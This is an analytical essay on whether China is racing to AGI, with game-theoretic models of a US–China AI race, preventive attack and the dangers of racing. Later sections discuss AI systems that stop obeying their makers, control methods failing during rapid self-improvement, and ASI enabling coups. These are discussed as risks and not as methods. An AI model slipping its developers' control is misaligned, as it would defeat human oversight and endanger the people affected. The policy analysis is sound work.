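China could be working on AGI without racing to it, since a state that funds AGI research as one of many AI projects is not putting speed ahead of its other aims. The Chinese government and Chinese companies may also have different goals. DeepSeek's founder could be as eager to build AGI as the head of OpenAI without the government sharing that goal.

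### What the Chinese state has said about AGI

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a national AI plan. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives one of the plan's purposes as "to build China's first-mover advantage in the development of AI". China Justice Observer's *The Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2017) lists the plan's goals as keeping pace with the world's most advanced countries by 2020, making major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025, and generally leading the world by 2030.

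These goals are for AI as a whole, including its everyday applications. The phrase "first-mover advantage" appears alongside ambitions such as becoming an innovative nation, and the passage doesn't suggest that being first would let China dominate other countries. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* describes the plan as full of vague and grandiose ambitions, which is typical of such documents, but also finds real signals in it.

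The strongest case that Beijing has since made AGI a goal is *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (October 2025), from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. It traces AGI from a research topic in 2017 to what it calls an explicit policy goal by 2025. The table lists the main statements by the state. Most come from that article, but the Politburo discussion of April 2023 comes from *Chasing artificial general intelligence* (2025), a note by the consultancy Sinolytics, and the entries for the AI Plus plan and the Five-Year Plan come from Transformer.

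| Date | Source of the statement | What it contains about AGI |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | State Council, national AI plan | General AI is a topic for research |
| October 2018 | Xi Jinping, to the Politburo | Scientists should enter the "uncharted zones" of AI, with no mention of AGI by name |
| April 2023 | Politburo | Explicit discussion of AGI |
| May 2023 | Beijing city government | A plan to explore "new paths toward AGI", with pooled computing power and open training data |
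| April 2025 | Xi Jinping, to the Politburo | A call to win the advantage in AI, with AGI at most implied |
| August 2025 | State Council, AI Plus plan | No reference to AGI |
| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | China will "explore development paths" for AGI |

Sources disagree about whether China's AI Plus plan targets AGI. Transformer finds no mention of AGI in the plan, while the Jamestown Foundation says it ties AGI-linked targets to milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035. The passages the foundation quotes from the plan are about AI agents, scientific models and "AI-native enterprises", and none uses the term AGI.

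These statements show that the Chinese state takes AGI seriously. None of them, as quoted in these sources, sets a date for AGI itself or calls for reaching it before the United States. Sinolytics concluded in July 2025 that China had not officially made AGI a national goal.

Part of the disagreement comes from translation. Transformer points out that the Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". The Jamestown Foundation counts a "General Artificial Intelligence Innovation Application Competition", which drew more than 120 enterprises in Inner Mongolia in December 2023, as a step towards AGI. The name could equally describe a contest for business uses of chatbots. In June 2025 the industry ministry told officials to coordinate "general large models and industry-specific large models". The foundation takes this as a sign that AGI had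 become part of national industrial strategy, but the phrase seems to distinguish broad products from specialised ones.

A phrase Xi used in April 2025 causes a similar problem. The Jamestown Foundation first translates it as "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage", which sounds a lot like Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. Later in the article, it translates the same words as "gaining the upper hand and securing an advantage". The Chinese, 占领先机、赢得优势, implies moving early but has no word for "decisive".

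### State programmes, chips and electricity

The Chinese state also funds AGI research. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, looked for evidence of this in scientific papers from 2018 to 2022 for its report *China's Cognitive AI Research*. Most of the papers were about routine applications, but a significant number dealt with technologies that could lead to AGI. CSET concluded that China's claims to be working towards AGI are genuine.

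*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), also for CSET, is the most detailed study of a single programme. In May 2021 an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the technology company Huawei and a development zone in Wuhan announced a platform for AGI. In November 2022 a second group, led by Peking University, set up an institute in the city to build a "social simulator", a virtual society with millions of simulated inhabitants. Officials could use it to test policies and monitor people's movements. Its designers think AI is more likely to become general if it learns by acting in a realistic environment than if it only predicts text.

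Hannas and colleagues conclude that China and the United States are in a race to AGI, and that the Chinese government shares this goal with DeepSeek and other companies. Their evidence supports the claim about the goal better than the one about a race. The AI computing centre central to the Wuhan project grew from 100 petaflops in 2021 to 400 in September 2024. If these figures are for the half-precision arithmetic that AI centres usually quote, 400 petaflops is roughly the output of 400 Nvidia H100 chips, while Elon Musk's xAI announced a data centre with 100,000 H100s that same month.

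In January 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a policy group founded by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, said in a memo to the US president that China was better organised than the United States to pursue AGI. The memo, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, names two Chinese programmes that openly aim at AGI, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), and notes that the United States had no national programme with AGI in its name.

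The memo is right about the government programmes, but counting them is a poor way to compare the two countries' ambitions, because most American AGI research happens in companies. According to the memo's own figures, private investment in AI in 2023 was almost nine times as large in the United States as in China. Ranking the countries by investment would put the United States far ahead in the pursuit of AGI.

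The memo also cites chips and electricity. It estimates that the Chinese government has pledged well over $100 billion to the country's chip industry since the mid-2010s, at least twice the American federal figure. In 2022 China generated about twice as much electricity as the United States. Both are real advantages, but China would want them even without any interest in AGI. Zilan Qian of the research organisation GovAI responds to the point about electricity in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, writing that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's supply and that electricity cannot replace the advanced chips China lacks.

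Transformer finds no concerted move by Beijing to pool China's scarce chips in one project. A government racing to AGI would probably do so, much as Washington put the work on the atomic bomb under a single army command in 1942.

### What Chinese companies want

Chinese companies' ambitions are easier to document. In September 2025 Wu Yongming, the head of Alibaba, called AGI a certainty and said the ultimate goal was ASI. The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu AI have also said they want to build AGI. In June 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap with American ones on AI that improves itself.

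By November Zhipu was aiming for its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026). Tencent's chief AI scientist described self-improving AI as "a very plain idea". Jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not in ASI. If that impression is right, they are pursuing a less powerful technology than the one most arguments about decisive advantage depend on.

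Chinese AI companies spend much less than American ones. Zhipu raised about $2 billion in total from private investors and its stock-market listing, while Microsoft has put $13 billion into OpenAI. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about one-twentieth as many staff as Anthropic. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by Transformer, says Chinese developers are racing to make AI efficient, widely used and built into physical machines. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this focus partly to limits on the industry and partly to Beijing's priorities.

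Low spending is weak evidence of what Chinese companies want, because a company that cannot buy enough chips may already be going as fast as it can. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, says it would make no sense for Chinese companies to bet everything on computing power when they have fewer chips and less money. If that is the reason, they may want AGI despite spending little on it, and they could spend more if chips became easier to get.

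The release of model weights is more informative. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu all let anyone download their leading models. A government that expected the first AGI to decide the balance of power would have good reason to stop them. But a follower gives away less by publishing than a leader does, so a better test would be whether Beijing still let a Chinese company release its weights after that company took the lead.

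Chinese companies' ambitions to build AGI might count as state ambitions, because the Communist Party can direct private companies. The Jamestown Foundation describes a system in which the state builds computing centres and sets standards, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance are expected to turn breakthroughs into products. This system gives Beijing the means to organise a race quickly, but it is not evidence that Beijing has decided to do so.

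### A policy of wide use

China's main AI policy is about using the technology. The State Council published the AI Plus plan in August 2025, naming it after Internet Plus, a 2015 programme to bring the internet into more industries. The plan's most urgent aims are to strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population. Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, a Russian-language summary of a Foreign Policy article, gives targets of 70% penetration for AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030, although it is not clear how anyone would measure this. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

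The emphasis had not changed much by October 2026, when the Party leadership and the State Council issued new guidelines. According to VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation*, the 19 measures would extend AI Plus, set up systems to monitor AI risks and respond to emergencies, speed up breakthroughs in important technologies, and discourage duplicate investment. A government racing to build a technology usually tolerates duplication. The Manhattan Project, for example, pursued several ways of enriching uranium as well as plutonium, because nobody knew which would work first.

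American observers have described the same priorities. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported in September that Chinese officials were focused on wide domestic use of AI that they could monitor and steer. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

AEI's *China's AI Strategy* (2025) reports that Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked at a 2025 CNAS event why the American lead in AI had not caused more trouble between the United States and China. Krejsa said that if he were Xi and heard what American AI companies were saying, he would find even a shaky American lead "nearly intolerable". The panel largely left his question unanswered. AEI's explanation is that Chinese policymakers care much more about near-term use of AI. They might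 also believe the companies' claims and expect to catch up within months, or they might be alarmed and careful not to show it.

In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues judged that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they do not think China is obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach it first. Their judgement leaves open what China does in secret or might do later. It also relies partly on Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the research behind the Transformer article, so the two sources are not independent.

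CSET replied to two opinion pieces, by Schmidt and by Jack Shanahan, that praised China for concentrating on practical uses of AI. CSET agrees that the United States focuses too narrowly on large language models, but says that China is pursuing widespread use and AGI at the same time, by several technical routes, and sees no conflict between them. American Affairs considers Beijing's wish to lead the world in AI beyond dispute, but argues that Beijing measures success differently.

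The evidence probably best supports the view that the Chinese state wants AGI and funds research on it, but that AGI is one of several aims and public policy gives more attention to the wide use of AI. So the claim that China is already racing is poorly supported for the state and better supported for a few companies, which have less money than their American rivals.

The claim that China will soon be racing is harder to rule out. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language about such a risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs. The article did not call for slowing AI development. Leaders who expect an intelligence explosion might want to prevent one or to be the first to have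 one.

### The case for assuming the worst

A defender of the scenario sets can accept all this and still argue that planners should assume a race. Intentions can change within a few years. The Pentagon estimated that China had a little over 200 nuclear warheads in 2020 and more than 600 by 2024, after decades of keeping its arsenal small. Governments also hide their intentions. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme to make them.

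Planners should therefore prepare for what a rival can do. Chinese models are only months behind American ones, and Beijing could order companies to pool their chips and researchers. If the United States wrongly assumed that China was holding back, it might not discover the mistake until China had a lasting advantage. Wrongly assuming a race would waste some money but still leave the United States with better AI.

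Let *p* be the chance that China is racing or soon will be, *B* the harm that speeding up would prevent if it is, and *C* the harm that speeding up would cause if it isn't. Speeding up is worthwhile only if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. *B* therefore has to be larger than *C* if the chance is 50%, more than four times as large if it is 20%, and more than 19 times as large if it is 5%. The defender is right that a small chance of a race can justify a large effort, provided that a mistaken race does comparatively little harm.

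But the harm could be much worse than wasted money. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would leave less time and money for making AI do what people intend, encourage secrecy, and make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together on safety. If racing raised the chance that people lost control of superintelligence, a mistaken race could be as irreversible as a mistaken assumption of restraint. Avoiding the worst case would then no longer be a reason to race, since either choice could lead to one. The arithmetic also favours the defender because it leaves out the extra danger of speeding up when China is racing too.

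*B* may be smaller than it appears. It includes a lasting defeat only if the first state to reach AGI would gain a decisive and lasting advantage, and only to the extent that speeding up would prevent China from getting there first.

Planning for capabilities can also produce the wrong forecast. In 1957 the US Air Force predicted that the Soviet Union would have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960, based on what Soviet factories could produce. The Soviet Union had only a handful by then, because its leaders chose not to build that many. The Foreign Policy article draws the comparison with AI and adds that Washington may be measuring the wrong thing. If China is mainly trying to spread AI through its own economy and sell it abroad, the United States could reach AGI first and still lose to China in AI adoption and exports.

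Once a government assumes it is in a race, new evidence may not change its mind. The Manhattan Project began partly out of fear, reasonable at the time, that Germany would build an atomic bomb. In November 1944, Allied investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was far from having one, but the United States continued work on its own bomb, now for use against Japan.

Qian sees something similar in the American debate about AI. In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies slow down, but by no more than democracies' lead over China. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. Chinese models have trailed American ones on benchmarks for the past year, yet many Americans still describe China as catching up. If no lead is ever large enough, the assumption of a race justifies speeding up indefinitely.

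Worst-case planning justifies writing a scenario in which China races in secret, but planners also need scenarios in which China does not race, so that they can compare the consequences of being wrong in either direction. Worst-case planning also supports precautions that are useful in both cases, such as protecting model weights from theft. Intelligence agencies could watch for signs that Beijing had changed course, including a national AGI project with pooled chips, an end to the release of open models, or limits on foreign travel by leading researchers.

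### How American statements look from Beijing

A Chinese official who followed the same rule could cite several American documents. A commission that advises Congress has recommended racing to AGI. The SCSP memo promises "dominance for the next century" and calls for options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that others turn against the United States. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan opens by describing a race for global dominance.

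At a summit in Shenzhen chaired by Xi on 19 November 2026, Trump said that the United States was the world leader in superintelligence and would not allow global regulation to control or stifle it (quoted in The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). But the next day he said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails".

Chinese writers already see American policy as a single national effort. Zhou Li's essay *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (周, 2026) describes Stargate, a $500 billion plan for American data centres, as an attempt to consolidate the US advantage. It also cites foreign reports that American forces used generative AI to select targets in operations against Iran.

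Fu Xiaoqiang, who heads a think tank with links to China's intelligence services, wrote in a Party newspaper in November 2026 that some countries use their technological superiority to contain their adversaries. He named no country, but his examples were economic decoupling, broken supply chains and laws enforced abroad, all common Chinese complaints about the United States. According to Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026), he wanted China to depend less on foreign technology and wanted its leaders to prepare for worst-case scenarios.

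An American would object that this picture is one-sided. A White House adviser has dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a distraction, the administration has allowed some sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China, and the Pentagon has labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Rendall and colleagues see the looser chip controls as a sign that Washington has not consistently tried to race either. Even Zhou sees deep contradictions within the American government over who should control AI.

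A planner in Beijing who assumed the worst would have to set these facts aside, because the adviser could be concealing the government's real aims, the chip sales could stop at any time, and Washington could take over the AI companies in an emergency. An American planner who also assumed the worst would dismiss Xi's remark in July 2026 that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" as an attempt by the country in second place to slow the leader down.

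If both countries' leaders are taken at their word, American leaders have given Beijing stronger grounds to assume a race than Chinese leaders have given Washington. If American officials think Beijing would be wrong to conclude from speeches, think-tank memos and company ambitions that the United States is racing, they should give the same kinds of evidence from China no more weight.

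## Whether a first-mover prize makes racing the rational choice

Even if planners in Washington and Beijing expect each other to race, they still have to decide whether racing would leave their own country better off. Premise 5 of the race argument is that it would, because speeding up improves a state's chance of being first at an acceptable risk. Game theory can test this premise because it studies choices in which each side's best move depends on what the other does.

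### RAND's model of two countries

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model the race as a single decision made by each of two identical countries. Without knowing the other's choice, each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI, and it receives a payoff *A*. The other can still adopt the technology and receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other is first with probability *x*, which is below one half.

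If either country accelerates, both lose an amount *c*, which covers misuse of AGI, loss of control over it and instability between great powers. This is easiest to think of as an expected loss, so if haste added a 2% chance of a disaster that each country valued at minus 1,000, *c* would be 20.

Suppose the rival is cautious. A country that is also cautious expects half of *A* plus half of *B*. If it accelerates, it expects (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*. Accelerating is therefore better by

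(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*.

The gain from haste is the extra chance of being first multiplied by how much better it is to be first than second. A country facing a cautious rival should accelerate only if this gain is larger than *c*.

Now suppose the rival accelerates. Both countries will bear *c* whatever the first one does, so *c* does not affect its choice. Accelerating is always better, by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

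If the gain from haste is above *c*, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the gain is below *c*, they are in a coordination game, in which mutual caution and mutual racing are both stable.

In this example, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.3:

| Prize *A* and cost *c* | Both cautious | Accelerate alone | Stay cautious alone | Both accelerate | Game |
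|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A* = 100, *c* = 5 | 70 | 77 | 53 | 65 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| *A* = 100, *c* = 20 | 70 | 62 | 38 | 50 | Coordination game |
| *A* = 200, *c* = 20 | 120 | 132 | 68 | 100 | Prisoner's dilemma |

In the first row, the gain from haste is 0.2 × 60 = 12, which exceeds the cost of 5. Raising the cost *c* to 20 makes caution stable. Doubling the prize then raises the gain to 32 and brings the dilemma back, though AGI is just as dangerous as before. At *c* = 20, the dilemma returns once the prize exceeds 140.

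Abraham and colleagues call their model mathematically neutral. The formula is, but an official who uses it has to supply *A*, *B* and *c*, which nobody can measure. Someone who accepts premises 2 and 3, that the first state gains a decisive and lasting advantage, will enter a large gap between first and second place and find that racing is rational. If defeat meant subjugation, *B* might be minus 100, and the gain from haste would be 40 with a prize of only 100. Abraham and colleagues assume that *B* is positive, but the same algebra works for negative values. If the second state can catch up quickly, the gap is smaller. With *A* at 100 and *c* at 5, the dilemma disappears once second place is worth more than 75.

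The answer also depends on how much haste improves a country's chance of being first. If Arbel and Tokson are right that a leader who speeds up often speeds up its followers, *x* would be closer to one half. In the first row of the table, caution becomes stable if a cautious country has more than about a 42% chance of being first.

In a coordination game, a country also has to judge what its rival will do. Caution is the better choice if the chance that the rival is cautious exceeds the gain from haste divided by *c*. In the second row, that chance must exceed 60%. If *c* were 100, it would only need to exceed 12%. Evidence about Chinese intentions therefore matters most when the danger is moderate.

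Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is in nobody's self-interest, because its costs are higher and its benefits lower than advocates suppose. In RAND's model, this would make mutual caution the best outcome, but it would not justify caution by a country that was sure its rival was racing.

### A race that takes many rounds

Governments can change their policies as AI develops, so Abraham and colleagues also model a race in rounds. In each round, both countries choose a pace. With probability 1 − *p*, one of them develops AGI and the game ends. Otherwise each collects an interim return, such as income from ordinary AI products, and they play again.

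In the simpler version, each country chooses a pace and keeps to it until AGI arrives. Let *C* be a country's interim return in each round when both are cautious, and *F* its return when it accelerates alone. Mutual caution is stable if

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*.

In the first row of the table, accelerating against a cautious rival gains 7. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the left side is 7 × 0.1/0.9, or about 0.8. A country that earned at least this much more per round from caution would stay cautious, even though the single-round game is a prisoner's dilemma.

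Interim returns can also undermine caution. In the second row, a country that accelerates alone loses 8, but it would still do so if the faster pace brought in at least 0.9 more per round. AI companies are probably closer to this position, since they can usually earn money from a product sooner if they release it sooner. Caution might pay better if accidents drove customers away from hasty developers.

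In the other version, countries can respond to what their rivals have done. Abraham and colleagues consider a "grim trigger" strategy, in which both stay cautious until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. If interim returns are zero, *c* is 5 and AGI again has a 10% chance of arriving each round, a country that stays cautious expects 70. A country that accelerates first has a 10% chance that AGI arrives while it is ahead, which is worth 77, and a 90% chance of ending up in a mutual race worth 65. Its average is 66.2, so it does better by staying cautious.

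The head start would be worth more if AGI were more likely to arrive soon. At a 50% chance of arrival per round, cheating would yield 71. Belief in an imminent AGI can therefore make racing rational for governments that would cooperate if they expected a longer wait. Cheating is also worthwhile if the rival is slow to notice. At a 10% chance per round, a country that cheated unnoticed for five rounds would expect slightly less than 70, but after six it would expect almost 71. The threat of punishment thus depends on verification, which Abraham and colleagues consider essential to cooperation.

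Root (2026), in the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds wonder weapons, repeated rounds and preemptive strikes, and each addition makes competition and instability worse.

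The disagreement matters because repetition encourages caution only when a country that cheats expects to be punished in later rounds. A country would have little reason to fear punishment if it expected a wonder weapon to win the contest or thought it could strike before its rival responded. Root's model allows for cooperation on nonproliferation once it includes accumulating risks such as misuse and misalignment. In both RAND papers, then, a large enough shared danger can give rivals a reason to cooperate.

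### What the model takes for granted

Abraham and colleagues list many of their simplifications, including that AGI is certain to arrive. Relaxing this assumption alone would not change the comparison between the expected prize and the expected disaster, since a 50% chance that AGI was possible would halve both. But the model has no separate cost of speeding up, and an accelerated programme uses money and staff whether or not it produces AGI. In the first row of the table, if that cost were 2, a country facing a cautious rival should accelerate only if it thought the chance of AGI was above about 29%.

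So far, the countries have also agreed about the payoffs. Suppose instead that the United States puts *c* at 5 and China puts it at 20. The United States will accelerate whatever China does. China would prefer mutual caution, but if it knows what the United States thinks, it will accelerate too, so a race can start even when only one government considers the danger small.

The same thing can happen if the countries value the prize differently. If China cared mainly about using AI widely, it might value being first only 20 more than being second, so its gain from haste would be 4. With *c* at 5, it would prefer caution if the United States were cautious, but would still accelerate if the United States did.

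The most important simplification is that both countries suffer *c* in full if either accelerates. A cautious country that beats a hasty rival to AGI suffers the same *c* as if the rival had won. This is reasonable for the danger of war, which the race itself might cause, but much less so for loss of control, because the cautious country has built the safer system.

Suppose the countries bear the cost only if an accelerated programme wins, and *A* is again 100. A cautious country then has a 30% chance of beating a racing rival and avoiding the disaster. Below a cost of about 17, each country should race. Between 17 and 40, each should do what it expects the other to do. Above 40, a country should be cautious even if it knows its rival is racing. In RAND's version, no cost is high enough to make caution the better response to a racing rival.

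### When the winner's own caution counts

The idea that safety depends on the winner comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016), whose model much of this work builds on. In the model, several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that it avoids a disaster.

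A success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's success is worth 1 minus the teams' "enmity", which runs from 0 to 1, so at full enmity losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

If two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and capability varies over the same range as safety, from 0 to 1, then at full enmity each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity falls by half, both take full precautions. But with five teams at that lower enmity, the chance of disaster is 60%.

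Better information can make the race more dangerous. In a model with two teams, full enmity and capability ranging from 0 to 2, there is no risk of disaster when nobody knows anyone's capability. The risk is about 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if everyone knows everyone's. A leader who knows that a rival is close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead, while a leader with a large lead can be careful. Published measurements of the gap between American and Chinese AI could therefore increase the danger when the gap is small.

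Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's victory. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, drops this assumption. In its model, states choose between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. A win by a racing state carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, and a win by a pausing state carries none. The 15% is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, whose estimates vary widely.

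Whether to pause depends mainly on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good a safe victory would be. The formulas give two thresholds for two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest whose outcome depends closely on capability. A mutual pause is stable if a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If it is at least about nine times as bad, a state should pause even if its rival races. The thresholds fall to about 0.8 and six if the winner's advantage is 30% smaller, and they also fall if there is more uncertainty about who would win.

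The results differ when one state is ahead. If the leader's advantage is slightly larger than the boost a rival would get from racing, the leader should pause regardless of what its rival does once a catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad as a safe victory is good. The laggard should keep racing against a paused leader until that ratio reaches about 3.6. Between these two ratios, the leader pauses and the laggard tries to overtake it, which is what American opponents of a pause fear China would do.

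Roussel and colleagues call their cautious option a moratorium, but in their model one side always wins the race, and a state that pauses can still be the winner. The result supports slow and careful development more than it supports a ban, under which nobody would get the prize. Two of the seven co-authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that there currently appears to be little room for a moratorium, but argue that governments are coming to see loss of control as more harmful. They mostly cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes governments set up in 2023 and 2024, which are weak evidence of how much risk a government would accept in a crisis.

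### Once the race is under way

RAND's finding that a large enough danger can make caution stable assumes that the countries have not yet started to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) examines the end of a race, when each side must decide whether to deploy AGI before the other does. If the system is unsafe, both sides suffer the same catastrophe no matter who deployed it.

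Suppose AGI is worth 30 to whoever deploys it first, provided there is no disaster, and nothing to the other side. Deploying it costs 10 and carries a 20% chance of a disaster in which each side loses 100. The first to deploy expects 24 − 20 − 10, or minus 6, and the other side expects minus 20. Each side would therefore rather deploy first than let the other do so, even though it expects a loss either way. If each side lost 1,000 in a disaster, the first to deploy would expect minus 186 and the other side minus 200, so deploying first would still be better by 14.

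Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of cases in which states deploy at an expected loss. This region grows as the disaster gets worse. On this view, a serious but survivable AI accident would not stop the race. In RAND's model, such an accident could stop it if it convinced both governments that *c* was higher than they had thought.

Tan's calculation compares deploying first with letting the rival deploy. If both sides could wait, each would get zero in this example, which is better than minus 6. The result is therefore strongest when a government is convinced that its rival is about to deploy, and much weaker several years before that. The same is true of RAND's model, where *c* also drops out when the rival accelerates.

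The race gets worse when each side thinks its own AGI is safer than its rival's. Suppose each believes that its own AGI has a 20% chance of causing the disaster and its rival's has a 30% chance. If the disaster would mean a loss of 100, this belief adds 10 to the benefit of deploying first, which would cover the cost of deployment even if the AGI were worth nothing. If the loss would be 1,000, it adds 100. A government that thinks it is more responsible than its rival can therefore treat a greater danger as a stronger reason to hurry.

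Sharing the prize would reduce the pressure to race. With the original figures, if the second side were guaranteed 40% of AGI's value, neither side would deploy until the total value reached 62.5, the point at which the two together could expect to gain. But if AGI gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage, the owner could break the promise, so prize-sharing would be least credible in the situation where the states most needed it.

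### If nobody builds it

In both RAND's single-round model and Roussel and colleagues' model, one country wins even when both are cautious. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post, instead supposes that if both sides hold back, neither builds superintelligence and nothing changes. A state should then hold back against a rival that does the same if the expected harm from building outweighs the expected benefit. If human extinction or permanent loss of control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the harm outweighs the benefit when the probability of such a catastrophe is above 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

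Commenters on the post question whether leaders would weigh the outcomes this way. A head of government who thought superintelligence could greatly extend human lives, including their own, might value winning very highly and so accept a higher risk of catastrophe before choosing restraint.

The post argues that above the threshold the race is a coordination game, however bad it would be to lose. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) likewise describes the contest as a trust dilemma. But the worse losing would be, the more each side needs to trust the other before holding back. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% and a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing to a rival is as bad as winning is good, a state should hold back when it is at least 44% sure that its rival will too. If losing is as bad as the catastrophe, it needs to be at least 80% sure. Officials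 who tell the public that defeat would mean enslavement therefore make restraint harder to choose, even when both governments would prefer it.

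## Preventive attack, sabotage and other dangers of a race

A country that is losing a race to AGI can speed up, or it can attack the leader before the leader finishes its system. The bigger the prize for coming first, the stronger the motive for such an attack, and Katzke and Futerman conclude that the argument for racing is self-defeating.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman grant advocates of racing two assumptions: that ASI gives the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally, putting their own survival first. They do not defend either assumption, but argue that anyone who holds both should find racing too dangerous.

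The assumption about military advantage holds only if ASI strengthens armed forces suddenly, and enough to defeat nuclear deterrents, which is doubtful. If the improvement were gradual, rivals could keep up with projects of their own, or see the danger years ahead and interfere.

If ASI would let the United States permanently subordinate other states, and nothing they did afterwards would work, a nuclear power that saw the United States approaching ASI would have to act early. It could try to avoid all-out nuclear war by hitting data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks, conventional missiles or, at worst, small nuclear weapons, gambling that Washington, which also wants to survive, would not retaliate in full. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the runners-up regularly ended up fighting the leader.

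They see only three ways to race without a serious risk of attack:

- Rivals do not realise what ASI would mean. But then they are not racing, and the United States has no reason to race either.
- The United States hides its project. Katzke and Futerman think the electricity use, the construction and the movements of well-known researchers would give it away. Even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.
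- Rivals expect to win. They would then have no need to attack, but the race would be so close that the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

The leader gains little by rushing if foreign spies can steal its work, because its rivals will keep pace. But if security is tight enough to stop the spies, attack becomes the rivals' main way to avoid defeat. Tight security would also concentrate the project in a few guarded sites, which are easier to hit.

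Katzke and Futerman are probably too confident that outsiders could follow a secret project. A government could hide a data centre inside a steelworks that already uses a lot of electricity. Even if outsiders could see the data centre, they could learn its size but not how close its owners were to ASI. Partial secrecy may be the most dangerous case, since a rival would know that a project existed but have to guess how much time was left.

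The next danger is losing control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but they argue that a decisive advantage would make it both more likely and worse. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would threaten its own makers if it stopped obeying them. To get so far ahead of other countries' AI, it would also have to improve extremely fast, probably by automating AI research. Control methods that worked on a weaker version might then fail before anyone could replace them, and a race would leave less time and money to find better ones.

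Miles Brundage argues in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues that companies already take fewer precautions when rivals are close. In 2025 outside testers typically had between a few days and a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had written policies that allowed them to relax safeguards if competitors did. Brundage accepts that better testing procedures explain some of the change. His evidence is about commercial rivalry, which would exist without any race between states. A government project would not compete for customers, but it would also escape much of the outside scrutiny that lets people like Brundage notice reduced precautions.

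The last danger is to the winner's own political system. Whoever controlled the ASI, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and the army as over China. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup far easier, and that the speed and secrecy of a race would keep the public out of the decisions. The United States might then lose its liberal democracy, which it had entered the race to protect.

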